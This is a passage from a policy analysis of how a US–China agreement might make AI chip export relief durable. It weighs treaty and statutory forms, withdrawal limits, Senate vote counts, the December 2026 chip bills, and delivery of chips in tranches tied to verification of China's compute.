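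Treaties were significantly less likely to end than executive agreements, even after Nyarko accounted for each agreement's subject and partner country, the president who signed it, and whether Democrats and Republicans shared control of government. He infers that the Senate's approval process makes treaties harder to conclude, so presidents use them for promises they mean to keep.

However, the data cannot show why an agreement ended. START I, a nuclear arms treaty, expired on schedule in 2009 after 15 years, but it drops out of the register just as a treaty abandoned by a president does. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, argues that Nyarko's study omits the most important variable, how long the parties meant the agreement to last. Many of the executive agreements in his data are sales of surplus American crops, which the parties renewed every few years with new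 quantities. The United States and Taiwan made four such deals by 1967. Nyarko's method would count each replacement as an ending, although the trade continued.

Koremenos has her own random sample of 234 agreements from around the world, 76 of which include the United States. Among those 76, executive agreements were much more likely than treaties to have a planned end date, and more likely to deal with matters where future gains and losses were hard to predict. AI chips fit that description, so a short executive agreement might suit them for reasons unrelated to weak commitment.

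The register also doesn't measure how reliable agreements are. In *Samsons or Methuselahs?*, another reply to Nyarko, Swaine notes that the register still lists agreements that a government has violated or that no longer matter to anyone. It may also drop an agreement because the other country left.

A deeper problem is that presidents do not choose legal forms at random. If they and the Senate choose treaties for matters they expect to last, treaties will last longer even if the form itself has no effect. Nyarko's controls for subject and partner reduce this problem but cannot remove it, and he is cautious about claiming that the treaty form causes agreements to last longer.

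His study is an even weaker guide to a chip deal that Congress approves after negotiators have finished it. Such agreements are rare, and most executive agreements authorised by Congress rest on laws passed in advance. His data also end in 2012, before Trump withdrew the US from the INF Treaty, the Open Skies Treaty and the climate convention. The study weakens Hathaway's claim that treaties are less reliable promises, but Beijing should not expect chip relief to last longer just because the Senate approved it.

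### Clauses that would tie a president

A withdrawal clause lets a later president leave an agreement lawfully, whatever form the agreement took. Nyarko cites an earlier count by Koremenos that found such clauses in 70% of a random sample of agreements. Negotiators could try to make leaving harder by writing limits on withdrawal into the agreement or the law that approves it.

A long notice period is the simplest limit on withdrawal. Members of the Paris Agreement could not give notice in its first three years, and withdrawal took effect a year after notice. Trump announced the first US exit in June 2017, and it took effect in November 2020, the day after the election he lost. Biden could then reverse it within weeks of taking office. But Trump had said in 2017 that the United States would immediately stop carrying out the agreement. A notice period would protect China only if the agreement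 obliged BIS to keep issuing licences until withdrawal took effect.

The model of China's choice gives a sense of what such notice might be worth. With a withdrawal risk of 10% a year and a loss of 20 when relief ends, the deal was worth 10 to China. If the United States had to keep selling for a year after announcing its exit, and China kept to the limit during that year, the deal would be worth about 12.7. If companies could also use the year to halve their losses, it would be worth about 17.3. The United States would not want to sell chips for a year to a country that had cheated, though, so the long notice should apply only to withdrawal without cause, and the agreement would have to allow faster suspension after a verified breach.

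Negotiators could also restrict the reasons for leaving. The ABM Treaty allowed a country to leave only if "extraordinary events" had put its "supreme interests" at risk. But each country decided for itself whether this had happened, and Bush declared that it had. A clause that allowed withdrawal only after a finding that China had cheated would be much stronger if the White House could not make that finding alone.

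Such a clause might also weaken the president's legal position at home. According to Just Security, the mainstream view is that a president may withdraw from a treaty unilaterally if the withdrawal is lawful under international law and neither the Senate's approving resolution nor a statute restricts it. The Office of Legal Counsel has also defended withdrawals that follow a treaty's terms. If the terms forbade withdrawal while China complied, a president who withdrew anyway could rely on neither argument. Whether a court would intervene is a separate question.

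The third possibility is to require Congress's consent to withdraw, as a December 2023 law does for NATO. That law bars a president from leaving without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, and it forbids spending money on an unauthorised exit. For a chip agreement, the Senate could put the same condition in its resolution approving a treaty, or Congress could put it in a statute.

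Lawyers usually assess such limits using Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 framework. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised his action, uncertain when Congress is silent and at its "lowest ebb" when he defies Congress. The law professors Bradley and Jack Goldsmith argued in 2019 that a president's authority to leave NATO would be "much less certain" if Congress barred it. *Congressional and Supreme Court Restraints on Treaty Termination* (2023) reports that they also thought courts would be substantially more likely to decide the case.

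Still, no court has tested the NATO law. *Can Trump Pull Out of NATO?*, an Executive Functions discussion between Bradley and Goldsmith after Trump threatened to leave, treats both the law's validity and the possibility of a lawsuit as open questions. Presidents can win such disputes, as in 2015, when the Supreme Court struck down a statute because it interfered with the president's exclusive power to recognise foreign governments.

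The US withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty is a discouraging precedent. In December 2019 Congress required the administration to warn it 120 days before giving notice to leave the treaty. The Trump administration gave notice in May 2020 without the full warning, and the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the requirement was unconstitutional. The United States left that November.

Congress would have a stronger case over chips, because the Constitution gives it power over foreign trade, but someone would still have to sue. E&E News' *Trump erased the Senate's 1992 vote on a climate treaty* reports that lawmakers could challenge the climate withdrawal by arguing that Trump had nullified a legislative vote, but legal scholars doubt that a court would accept them as proper plaintiffs. A company that had lost sales could show a more concrete injury, although Nvidia might hesitate to sue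 an administration it depends on for licences.

A rule copied from the NATO law would have two defects in a chip agreement. Officials could get round it by denying licences, so it would have to count a halt in licensing as a withdrawal. And if ending the relief always took two-thirds of the Senate, 34 senators could keep chip sales to China going after inspectors had caught it cheating. The president would therefore need the power to suspend sales on his own for cause, with Congress's consent required in other cases. He would then be tempted to call any withdrawal a response to cheating, so how well the rule limited him would depend on the evidence it required.

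### The votes, and what a ratification fight would signal

When the new Senate meets in January 2027, Democrats will hold 56 seats and Republicans 44, according to Lau and colleagues. Trump would need every Republican and 23 Democrats to ratify a treaty. A congressional-executive agreement would normally need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, or 16 Democrats if no Republican defected, and about 45 Democrats in the House. The lower threshold can decide the outcome. In 2012 a convention on the rights of disabled people won 61 votes in the Senate, enough to end debate on a bill, but failed because ratification needed 66.

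Even 60 Senate votes look out of reach at present. The Republican speaker and the Democratic leader of the House both back the push to tighten chip controls through the defence bill, and Senate Democrats have promised to investigate the administration's dealings with Nvidia. A senator who had just voted to tighten the controls would have to explain voting for a multi-year relaxation of them.

A compute limit might change some of these lawmakers' minds, because they object to sales for which China has given up nothing comparable. In an NBC exit poll cited by Lau and colleagues, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Some senators who worry about AI might accept chip sales in return for restraints on China. But no senator has had to vote on such an exchange, and a treaty would need 67 votes, which would be very hard to get for an untested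 idea.

The difficulty of ratifying a treaty might itself be useful. In work that Nyarko summarises, the political scientist Lisa Martin argued that a president who spends political effort on a treaty shows that he means to keep it, because one who planned to renege would choose an easier form. She studied 4,953 agreements from 1980 to 1999 and found that presidents tended to use treaties for more valuable relationships, such as those with richer partners. The law professor John Yoo stressed that a public fight over ratification also reveals how much the United States values the deal. His main example was a territorial dispute between the United States and China.

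Swaine doubts that other governments read the choice of form this way. He points out that senators insisted on a treaty for SALT II, the 1979 nuclear arms agreement with the Soviet Union, and again for a 2002 agreement with Russia. When the Senate imposes the form, the choice is weak evidence of the president's sincerity. A treaty can also fail to win Senate approval. Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on SALT II after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the treaty never came into force. A crisis over Taiwan could stop a chip treaty in the same way.

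Winning Senate approval also requires concessions. The Senate approved New START, a later nuclear treaty with Russia, by 71 votes to 26 in 2010, after Obama had promised about $85 billion to modernise the nuclear arsenal. Trump disliked the treaty but stayed in it throughout his first term. In a chip deal, senators would probably demand fewer chips or an easier exit for the US, and either would reduce what China gets.

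The argument from resolve also applies mainly to the president who signs, while China also worries about his successors. Beijing would learn more from who voted for the agreement than from the size of the fight over it. Support from senators of both parties, especially those likely to seek the presidency, would be some evidence that relief could survive the next election. A narrow defeat would be public evidence of the opposite. A president who expected to lose the vote would do better to begin with an executive agreement, because a defeat would show Beijing how many senators want the relief to end.

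## Writing chip relief into a statute

Whatever legal form an agreement takes, chip relief will depend on export rules that the executive branch can change without a vote in Congress. A statute could remove or narrow that power. Congress has used statutes to protect trade with China, but it has also used them to cut off that trade, and in December 2026 it was close to doing so again.

### What the 2018 act leaves to the executive

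The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the president power over exports and leaves the details to the Commerce Department. It lists aims, such as keeping American goods from strengthening hostile militaries, but does not say which AI chips China may buy or how many. BIS could therefore deliver the illustrative deal with a single rule creating a presumption of approval for up to 500,000 H200s a year, and could withdraw the relief with another rule.

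Few procedures would slow it down. The act exempts BIS from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law that makes agencies consult the public before issuing rules and defend their decisions in court. A company that loses a licence can appeal within the Commerce Department but generally cannot ask a judge to decide whether the reasons were good. The department must tell two congressional committees before it amends its regulations, but the committees have no vote. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, describes this as "broad authority to block or allow advanced chip exports without congressional input".

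Earlier export laws restricted the president slightly more. In 1982 Ronald Reagan blocked equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline, including equipment companies had already contracted to supply. Congress responded in 1985 with a rule that new foreign-policy controls could not interrupt existing contracts or licences unless the president certified that a breach of the peace posed a serious and direct threat to US strategic interests. The rule had a large gap, since it did not cover controls the president imposed for national security. Congress left the rule out of the 2018 act.

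### A model relief statute

For the illustrative deal, a relief statute might have five main clauses:

1. **Chips.** BIS must license the sale of up to 500,000 AI chips a year to Chinese buyers, each with no more processing performance than an H200, whatever year the chip went on sale.
2. **Conditions.** This duty lasts as long as the compute agreement is in force. Buyers must be civilian and must let inspectors count the chips.
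3. **New controls.** No official may refuse, delay or revoke a licence within the quota without publishing a finding that China has exceeded the compute limit or obstructed inspectors.
4. **Congress.** The president may suspend sales on such a finding. Ending them for any other reason takes a new act of Congress.
5. **Emergency.** The president may also suspend sales while US and Chinese forces are fighting each other.

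The word "must" in the first clause matters most, because it would require BIS to grant licenses that existing rules only allow it to grant. But a hostile administration could formally comply and never decide the applications. The statute would need a deadline, after which an unanswered application counts as approved. It would also need to let exporters sue, because otherwise the exemption in the 2018 act would probably leave nobody able to enforce the duty.

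Officials can also stop a sale without changing its licence. BIS can add the buyer to its Entity List, which names organisations that need special permission to receive US goods. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared an emergency block transactions with foreigners. The third clause would have to cover these powers, and it should also cover charges on sales. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025) reports that Trump said in August 2025 that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from high-end chip sales to China in exchange for approvals. An administration that could not refuse licences might instead demand a larger share, such as 50%.

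Nvidia could still halt shipments on its own, as it did in November, since Congress would be unlikely to force an American firm to supply Chinese customers.

The fourth clause has a precedent in the Trade Sanctions Reform and Export Enhancement Act of 2000. Under the act, a president who wants to impose a new unilateral embargo on food or medicine must report to Congress 60 days ahead and get its approval in a joint resolution, which has the force of law. Farm states wanted this protection because they had lost customers to embargoes. The act makes exceptions for war and imminent hostilities, and it also excludes anything on the government's export control lists. AI chips are on those lists, so the closest model for a relief statute excludes goods of this kind.

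A statute would protect chip sales better by requiring Congress to approve a cut-off than by allowing Congress to disapprove one. In INS v. Chadha (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot overturn an executive decision by a vote that never goes to the president. A resolution disapproving a cut-off would therefore go to the president who had ordered the cut-off, and he would veto the resolution. Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override him. If the law requires approval instead, sales continue unless Congress approves the cut-off.

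### How a broad exception undoes the rest

If senators replaced the fifth clause with permission to suspend sales whenever the president finds it "in the national security interest", a president could stop chip sales over a tariff dispute, and the other four clauses would hardly matter.

The Jerusalem Embassy Act of 1995 had this defect. It required the executive to open the US embassy to Israel in Jerusalem by the end of May 1999, but let the president protect national security interests by suspending the penalty for missing that date, six months at a time. Bill Clinton, George W. Bush and Barack Obama repeatedly signed waivers, and the embassy moved in 2018, under a president who wanted to move it. Presidents have also interpreted "national security" very broadly in trade policy. In 2018, Trump used a 1962 law on imports that threaten national security to impose tariffs on steel from Canada,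 a military ally. Courts rarely second-guess such findings.

The model of China's choice gives a rough estimate of how much a broad exception would weaken the statute. Suppose that of the 10% annual withdrawal risk, 6 points come from presidents acting over unrelated disputes, 2 from Congress and 2 from false alarms. A statute with a narrow exception might cut the presidential share to 1 point, which would lower the total risk to 5% and double the deal's value to China, from 10 to 20. With a broad exception, a president would just have to write a memorandum first, so the presidential share might fall only to 5 points and the deal's value would rise by less than a fifth. These shares are invented, but a statute with a broad exception could easily take a year to negotiate in Congress and leave China little better off.

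Leaving out the emergency clause would probably backfire. Few senators would vote for a law that required chip sales during a war, and a wartime president would ignore it. An exception that depends on an event everyone can see, such as fighting between the two countries' forces, would weaken the relief less than a broader one.

### What repeal takes

A later Congress can repeal any statute that grants chip relief. Chief Justice John Marshall accepted in Fletcher v. Peck (1810) that one legislature cannot limit a later one's power to pass ordinary laws. Even if the relief statute required a two-thirds vote for repeal, a later Congress could repeal that requirement along with the rest by a simple majority.

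Repeal, however, needs a majority in the House, normally 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, and the president's signature. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. So a president who supports the relief can keep it with the backing of 34 senators or 146 representatives. A president who opposes the relief would have to persuade Congress to repeal it, perhaps including some senators from the other party.

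A statute protects relief less when Congress can attach the repeal to a bill that has to pass. Trump vetoed the annual defence bill in December 2020, and both houses overrode him within days. Congress can also leave a statute in place but refuse to fund its implementation. Since 2011, a clause in the yearly spending laws has barred NASA from using its funds to work directly with China's government without special clearance. A similar clause could bar BIS from spending money to process Chinese licences, though the rule that unanswered applications count as approved might weaken its effect.

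The government sometimes has to pay compensation when a later Congress changes the law. In United States v. Winstar (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable to savings banks after a 1989 law took away accounting treatment that regulators had promised them by contract. An export licence is not a contract like this, because the government reserves the right to revoke it. Congress would have to create a right to compensation explicitly, and promising Nvidia money if chip sales to China stopped would be politically awkward.

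### The law that ended the yearly vote on China's tariffs

The best case for codification is the law that gave China permanent normal trade relations. Since 1980, Chinese goods had faced the same low US tariffs as goods from most countries, but under the Trade Act of 1974 the president had to renew this status every year, and Congress could overturn his decision. After the Chinese government killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, renewal was contested every year. The House voted to revoke the status in 1990, 1991 and 1992, and it survived because the Senate did not agree. If it had lapsed, average tariffs on Chinese goods would have risen from about 4% to about 37%.

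In 2000 Congress ended the yearly decision on China's trade status. The House voted 237 to 197 and the Senate 83 to 15, and the change took effect at the start of 2002, after China had joined the World Trade Organization. Congress required that China join on terms at least as good as those it had agreed with the United States in 1999, so China made its concessions in return for a more secure version of the trade status it already had.

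The tariffs hardly changed, but the threat of higher ones went away, so the episode is unusually useful for judging what security is worth. In the model's terms, h fell while b stayed about the same.

The threat had been worse for some goods than for others, so Pierce and Schott (2016), in *The Surprisingly Swift Decline of US Manufacturing Employment*, measured the gap in each industry between the normal tariff and the one that would have applied after revocation. They then compared industries with large and small gaps before and after the law. Where the gap had been large, imports from China grew faster and American employment fell more. An industry at the 75th percentile of the gap lost about 8% more of its jobs than one at the 25th. In the European Union, which had long given China low tariffs without a yearly threat, the size of the American gap did not predict job losses. This suggests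 that the threat mattered, rather than something about the goods themselves.

Handley and Limão (2017), in *Policy Uncertainty, Trade, and Welfare*, modelled why a threat that is never carried out should hold back trade. To start exporting, a company must spend money it cannot recover, on a factory or on finding buyers, so if tariffs might soar next year, it is better off waiting. They estimated the model using product-level growth in Chinese exports, and concluded that the reduced threat explained more than a third of the growth in China's exports to the United States between 2000 and 2005. For American consumers, the effect was like a permanent tariff cut of 13 percentage points.

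Critics doubt that the law had such a large effect. China also changed many of its own policies when it joined the WTO. Amiti, Dai, Feenstra and Romalis (2020) found that China's cuts to its own tariffs on imported parts made its exporters more productive and accounted for much of the fall in US prices. Alessandria and colleagues, using decades of US–China trade data, argue that exporters were still adjusting to the tariff cut of 1980, which had been largest for the same goods that faced the largest threat. In their account, the perceived risk of losing the low tariffs had fallen well before 2001. Comparing products also shows only relative effects, so the figure of a third depends on Handley and Limão's model being roughly right. Removing the threat probably increased trade, but the size of the increase is quite uncertain.

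The lesson about spending that cannot be recovered carries over best to chips. A Chinese company that builds a data centre around US chips is in much the same position as an exporter building a factory, and would also wait to invest if it expected the rules to change.

The law also lasted, but it did not protect China from new tariffs. From 2018, after Chinese factories had spent 16 years adapting to the American market, Trump put tariffs on most Chinese goods without touching China's permanent trade status. He used Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US Trade Representative act against foreign practices that the office finds unfair. The administration that wanted the tariffs therefore also wrote the finding they required. Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute for International Economics calculated that average US tariffs on Chinese goods rose from about 3% to about 19% in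 two years. A relief statute would have to keep an administration from using other laws this way to cut off chip sales.

China's trade status also had many supporters. Retailers wanted cheap goods, and farmers and manufacturers wanted access to the Chinese market. Support for chip relief would come mostly from Nvidia and a few other companies.

### When Congress took relief back

Satellite exports to China had a similarly small group of defenders. After 1989 a US law barred launching American satellites on Chinese rockets unless the president found a launch to be in the national interest, and both George H. W. Bush and Clinton repeatedly did so. In 1996 Clinton moved the licensing of commercial satellites from the State Department to the more permissive Commerce Department. That February a Chinese rocket carrying a satellite built by the American company Loral had crashed. Engineers from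 Loral and another manufacturer, Hughes, helped review the failure, and critics in Washington came to believe that their advice could improve Chinese missiles.

Congress used the defence bill of October 1998 to put commercial satellites back under the State Department's munitions rules, starting in March 1999. In February 1999 the administration blocked a $450 million satellite sale by Hughes to a Chinese-backed venture. Loral and the owners of Hughes's satellite business later paid penalties to settle the government's claims. Because the alleged offences were those of American companies, a cut-off like this would count as withdrawal without cause under a compute agreement, even though the lawmakers behind it were responding to real misconduct. The spying allegations around Nvidia have produced a similar reaction.

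Relief has seldom been as durable as the satellite restrictions. Congress did not restore the president's discretion until January 2013, and even then it kept the ban on exports to China.

Congress instead hedged on high-performance computers. After Clinton relaxed controls in 1995, reports emerged that an American company had sold machines to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. The defence act of November 1997 required exporters to notify the government before shipping computers above a set speed to countries including China, Russia and India. If any reviewing agency objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. The Commerce Department also had to check on every such computer after delivery, but it fell far behind in China.

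The act set the computer speed limit in law and let the president raise it only after reporting to Congress and waiting 180 days. Computers were improving so fast that the limit soon covered ordinary business computers. Clinton and George W. Bush raised it repeatedly, from 2,000 million operations a second on the government's scale to 190,000 by 2002, and Congress shortened the wait to 60 days. The reporting and waiting requirements never stopped a president who wanted to loosen controls, but they delayed each increase, and such delays would matter a lot for chips that are out of date within a few years.

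### The bills of December 2026

Congress is writing its own rules for AI chips, and they move away from relief. As of early December 2026, three bills were on course to be included in the annual defence bill. Senate Banking Committee Chairman Tim Scott was the last lawmaker who had to agree, and Eastland reported that he did so on 3 December. Negotiators were expected to release the final text within days, after which both houses still had to pass it and the president had to sign it. Eastland notes that a defence bill has passed every year for half a century, so the chip measures will probably become law, though Nvidia got a similar measure removed from the 2025 bill.

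The main bill for chip relief is the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), which Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, introduced with four colleagues on 30 April. It would add a new section to the 2018 act and sort data-centre chips into two classes by BIS's measure of total processing performance. "Covered" chips score 4,800 or more (an H200 scores about 15,800), or meet other tests of density and memory speed. BIS could still license them for China case by case. "Restricted" chips score 21,000 or more, including Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin chips, and BIS would have to refuse every application.

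A chip also falls into the banned class if it was first marketed after 1 January 2026 and scores at least 4,800. An H200 would remain legal to license, but an equally powerful new chip would not. Relief limited to older models would shrink as manufacturers stopped making them.

Reports differ on how long the ban would last. Lau and colleagues wrote on 1 December that the updated bill would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips, while Eastland wrote a few days later that the ban would last at least 18 months. The April text helps explain the difference. Its ban has no end date and no presidential waiver, but a separate provision freezes the definition of a restricted chip only until 24 months after the Commerce Department sends Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. BIS could then change the definition if the change would not harm national security, a committee of agencies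 approved it by majority vote, and Congress had 30 days' notice.

In July the Senate's version cut the ban from two years to 18 months, according to the Office of Sen. Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026), a press report that the senator's office reposted. The only two-year period in the April text is the freeze on the definition, so the 18 months are probably a shorter freeze, after which the ban continues but BIS may narrow it, and both reports could be right. But Banks says in his own summary, in WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), that the bill "extends" Trump's existing prohibition for 18 months, which sounds more like an expiry date. Settling this requires the final text, which was not public when Eastland wrote.

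An 18-month ban that began in December 2026 would end in mid-2028, within Trump's term. If the ban is instead permanent, and BIS can only adjust its boundary, a president who wanted to offer China much better chips would need either the agencies' agreement or a new law.

The House bill would have let Congress block a licence by passing a joint resolution within 30 days (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The Senate's April text drops this power and relies on notice and certification. Congress lost little in the change, since the president could have vetoed the resolution.

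The other two bills bear on relief less directly. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or similar monitoring on advanced chips sent abroad, which could later help inspectors. A June 2026 House amendment (House Rules Committee, 2026) also called for a report on whether to loosen export controls for chips with such mechanisms. The MATCH Act concerns chipmaking machines. US officials would first negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, and the administration would then impose controls on foreign companies' sales. Eastland reports that the final version lets companies service restricted machines in China with US permission, whereas an earlier version would have banned such servicing. By holding back Chinese chips, the MATCH Act would make US chips more valuable to China, which raises b in the model. It would also raise K, since China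 would have more trouble replacing US chips after a cut-off.

Trump's position is not settled. He has often said that China should not get Blackwell chips, and the White House added provisions to the AI Overwatch Act against Chinese use of chips in overseas data centres. But the administration had not endorsed the bills by November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*.

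### What a relief promise would have to repeal or waive

If the AI Overwatch Act passes in something like its April form, a president acting alone could no longer promise the illustrative deal with much confidence. The act would end existing licences for covered chips, including whatever remains of the approvals BIS had granted by May for nearly 880,000 chips. It would block all new licences until two weeks after the Commerce Department delivered its strategy. It would also ban blanket licences, so BIS could not approve a year's quota at once. Each licence would need at least 30 days' notice to Congress, or 60 in late summer.

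The certifications would be harder to satisfy than the delays. For every licence, BIS would have to certify that the buyer has not supported China's military, intelligence or surveillance services and will not do so. Tencent and Alibaba together held approvals for 225,000 chips, and the Pentagon lists both as Chinese military companies. BIS would also have to certify that the sale does not reduce the US lead in installed computing power. Any large sale would fail that test if it were read literally. An official could argue that chips sold under a ceiling only replace Chinese chips that would otherwise fill it, but this is true only if China would have reached the ceiling anyway. An administration that disliked the deal could refuse to certify and truthfully say it was following the law.

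To remove these obstacles, Congress could repeal the relevant parts for sales under a compute agreement by opening the relief statute with "notwithstanding section 1758A", the number the new section would have. Or it could let the president waive them while the agreement is in force. Senators would find a waiver easier to support, because they could leave the restrictions on the books and blame the president if the sales went badly. China would find a waiver less reassuring, since any president could let it lapse. Low US tariffs on Chinese goods depended on such a waiver for two decades before Congress made them permanent.

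## Delivering chips in stages as compliance is verified

A statute could order BIS to license 500,000 chips a year, but few members of Congress would want to ship any before China's compliance had been checked. Beijing would be just as reluctant to open its data centres before any chips arrived. Negotiators often handle this problem by dividing the exchange into stages. The US releases one tranche of chips after each verified act of compliance, or milestone, so neither side risks much at any step.

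Schelling argued for instalments in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). He imagined two people who would each give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other did the same. Whoever pays first may be cheated, so perhaps neither pays. If they split their gifts into many small payments, each risks only one payment at a time, and each has a reason to continue because stopping would end the other's payments too.

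Each of Schelling's donors can easily check whether the other has paid. Washington would find it harder to check whether China had hidden a data centre, so the success of delivering chips in stages depends on how well inspectors can verify each milestone.

### A schedule with four milestones

Suppose the United States releases two years of the illustrative deal's quota in ten tranches of 100,000 H200s, about one every ten weeks. Each of the first four tranches depends on a new kind of check, and the other six follow as long as the checks find nothing wrong.

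**Declaration.** China submits a register of its AI chips and large data centres. This needs no new technology, but the United States would struggle to tell whether the register was complete. Scher and colleagues suggest comparing such registers with several years of sales records from chipmakers and distributors. But they estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, and American sales records would not cover Huawei's chips. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) notes that the Trump administration thought Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000. A register that left out several hundred thousand chips might therefore look complete. The first tranche can only reward China for handing over a detailed register, so it should perhaps be smaller than the rest.

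Scher and colleagues would start monitoring at the largest sites, which are few and hold most of the chips. Their plan has monitors in place at clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, above 1,000 by day 10 and above 100 by day 100. Reaching the smallest clusters takes up to two years. The plan assumes that both governments have spent months preparing.

**Sample inspections.** Inspectors visit some of the declared sites and count the chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that governments could start doing this immediately, using security cameras to check that the chips stay where inspectors counted them. Suppose China declares 200 data centres and gives false counts for ten of them. Inspectors who visit 30 sites at random have an 81% chance of reaching at least one of the ten. If only one count is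 false, the chance falls to 15%, so they should also visit all the largest sites.

Visits to declared sites cannot reveal undeclared ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements and concludes that finding hidden chips is the first part of verification to fail as violations need less computing power. Satellites reliably spot sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI searched public sources for only the largest sites and has located the data centres that hold 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips.

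If China hid 250,000 chips at a single site, it would use as much power as a small city, and satellites would probably find it. Satellites could not reliably detect fifty sites of 5,000 chips each, and developers are getting better at training one model across many sites. But each site would need its own builders, suppliers and technicians, any of whom might talk. If the United States had a 3% chance of discovering each site, independently of the others, it would have a 78% chance of discovering at least one.

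Inspectors would also need access to suspected sites. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a country must admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year, but China could veto a visit in the executive council. A staged delivery schedule could work around the veto by treating a blocked visit as a missed milestone.

**Location.** Inspectors confirm that China's chips, including new arrivals, are still in declared sites. Nvidia has software that can show which country a chip is in. But *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that the software seems to work only on Blackwell-class chips, which are a generation newer than the H200. Early versions of such tools locate a chip to within a few hundred miles, which could reveal that someone had smuggled it out of China, but not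 whether it was in a declared data centre in Shanghai or a secret one in Hangzhou.

More precise location reporting would need chips that can protect a secret key from their owners, because anyone who extracts the key can fake the chip's location. Scher and Thiergart expected this to require better security than current chips have. For H200s, inspectors would have to rely on serial numbers, cameras and repeat visits, which work today but take a lot of labour. Chips sold under the deal would at least be easier to track than Chinese-made chips, since Nvidia could give inspectors the serial numbers before shipping.

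**Use.** The first three checks cover the illustrative deal's limit on how much computing power China may hold. If the two governments also limited the size of training runs, inspectors would need to know what the largest clusters were doing. Occasional visits would not be enough, because by Scher and colleagues' figures, 100,000 H100s could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in under three hours, and 10,000 in a little over a day.

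Methods for continuous monitoring are the least developed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that a data centre's power use may indicate whether it is training models or serving users. Scher and Thiergart doubt that this would work against a government trying to disguise its training. Inspectors could also repeat part of a declared computation to see whether the results match, but they would need a data centre that both governments trusted with their secrets.

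Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about restricting the connections between chips. Operators could, for example, put chips in groups of 128, with fast links inside each group and slow links to everything outside it. The slow links could carry text to and from users but not the much larger flow of data needed to train across groups. This needs only physical access and small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not have to see the operator's code. Other methods would take longer. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one kind of secure add-on processor for existing chips in under two years, but that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research. The fourth milestone might therefore begin as a joint trial, which China would host at a working data centre to earn its tranche.

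### How many chips must still be to come

Once a tranche of chips has arrived in China, the US can no longer withhold it to encourage compliance. The threat to stop deliveries therefore weakens as the schedule goes on, and a simple calculation shows when it becomes too weak.

Suppose that cheating would bring China a gain worth as much to it as 250,000 chips. The United States has an 80% chance of detecting the violation, and if it does, it cancels all the remaining tranches. With N chips still to come, China expects to lose 0.8 × N by cheating. The threat deters China as long as

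0.8 × N ≥ 250,000, which means N ≥ 312,500

After the sixth tranche, 400,000 chips are still to be delivered. China would expect to lose 320,000 of them by cheating, which is more than it would gain. After the seventh, 300,000 remain and the expected loss falls to 240,000, so China would expect to come out ahead by cheating.

The United States might also need time to find the violation and decide what to do. If this took 20 weeks, two more tranches would arrive in the meantime, and N would have to be at least 512,500. Deterrence would then fail after the fifth tranche. The table repeats the calculation for other chances of detection.

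| Chance of detection | Chips that must still be to come | Deterrence fails after tranche | The same, if the US takes 20 weeks to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 277,778 | 8 | 6 |
| 80% | 312,500 | 7 | 5 |
| 60% | 416,667 | 6 | 4 |
| 40% | 625,000 | 4 | 2 |
| 20% | 1,250,000 | never works | never works |

The problem could also affect earlier stages of the schedule. If Washington expects China to cheat after the seventh tranche, it has a reason to withhold that tranche. If Beijing foresees that, it has no reason to keep complying after the sixth, and the same reasoning applies at each earlier step. Governments seldom plan this many steps ahead, but they would notice the end of the schedule approaching.

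Making the later tranches larger helps only a little. With five tranches of 50,000 chips followed by five of 150,000, deterrence fails after the eighth tranche instead of the seventh, and China waits longer for most of its chips.

A better remedy is to have no last tranche. Chips become outdated, so China would keep needing replacements even after it reached the ceiling. If it had 1 million US chips that each stayed useful for four years, it would need 250,000 replacements a year.

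The model of China's choice gives a value for this continuing supply. If China expects x chips at the end of each year, discounts the future at a rate r and faces a withdrawal risk of h a year, the supply is worth x(1 − h)/(r + h) chips today. If r and h are both 10%, 250,000 chips a year are worth 1.125 million, far more than the 312,500 needed to deter cheating. With r still at 10%, the supply would deter cheating until h reached about 39%. A schedule of tranches therefore still depends on measures, such as a statute, that make withdrawal less likely.

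The replacements would also have to be chips that China still wanted. In 2025 Huawei did not expect to match the H200 until late 2027, according to Phillips-Robins. After that, China would lose much less if the United States stopped supplying H200s. Phillips-Robins and Tan propose allowing sales of chips that match the best ones China can make in large quantities. That limit would rise as China's chips improved, but China would then want the imports mainly because it could not make enough chips of its own. Under a compute agreement, Washington could allow sales of more powerful chips, because each one would use up more of China's ceiling. China would spend less on electricity and buildings without being allowed more computing power in total. The April version of the AI Overwatch Act would rule out such sales.

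### Who takes the risk at each step

Instalments do not divide the risk evenly, because China would still have to reveal its data centres before it received most of the chips.

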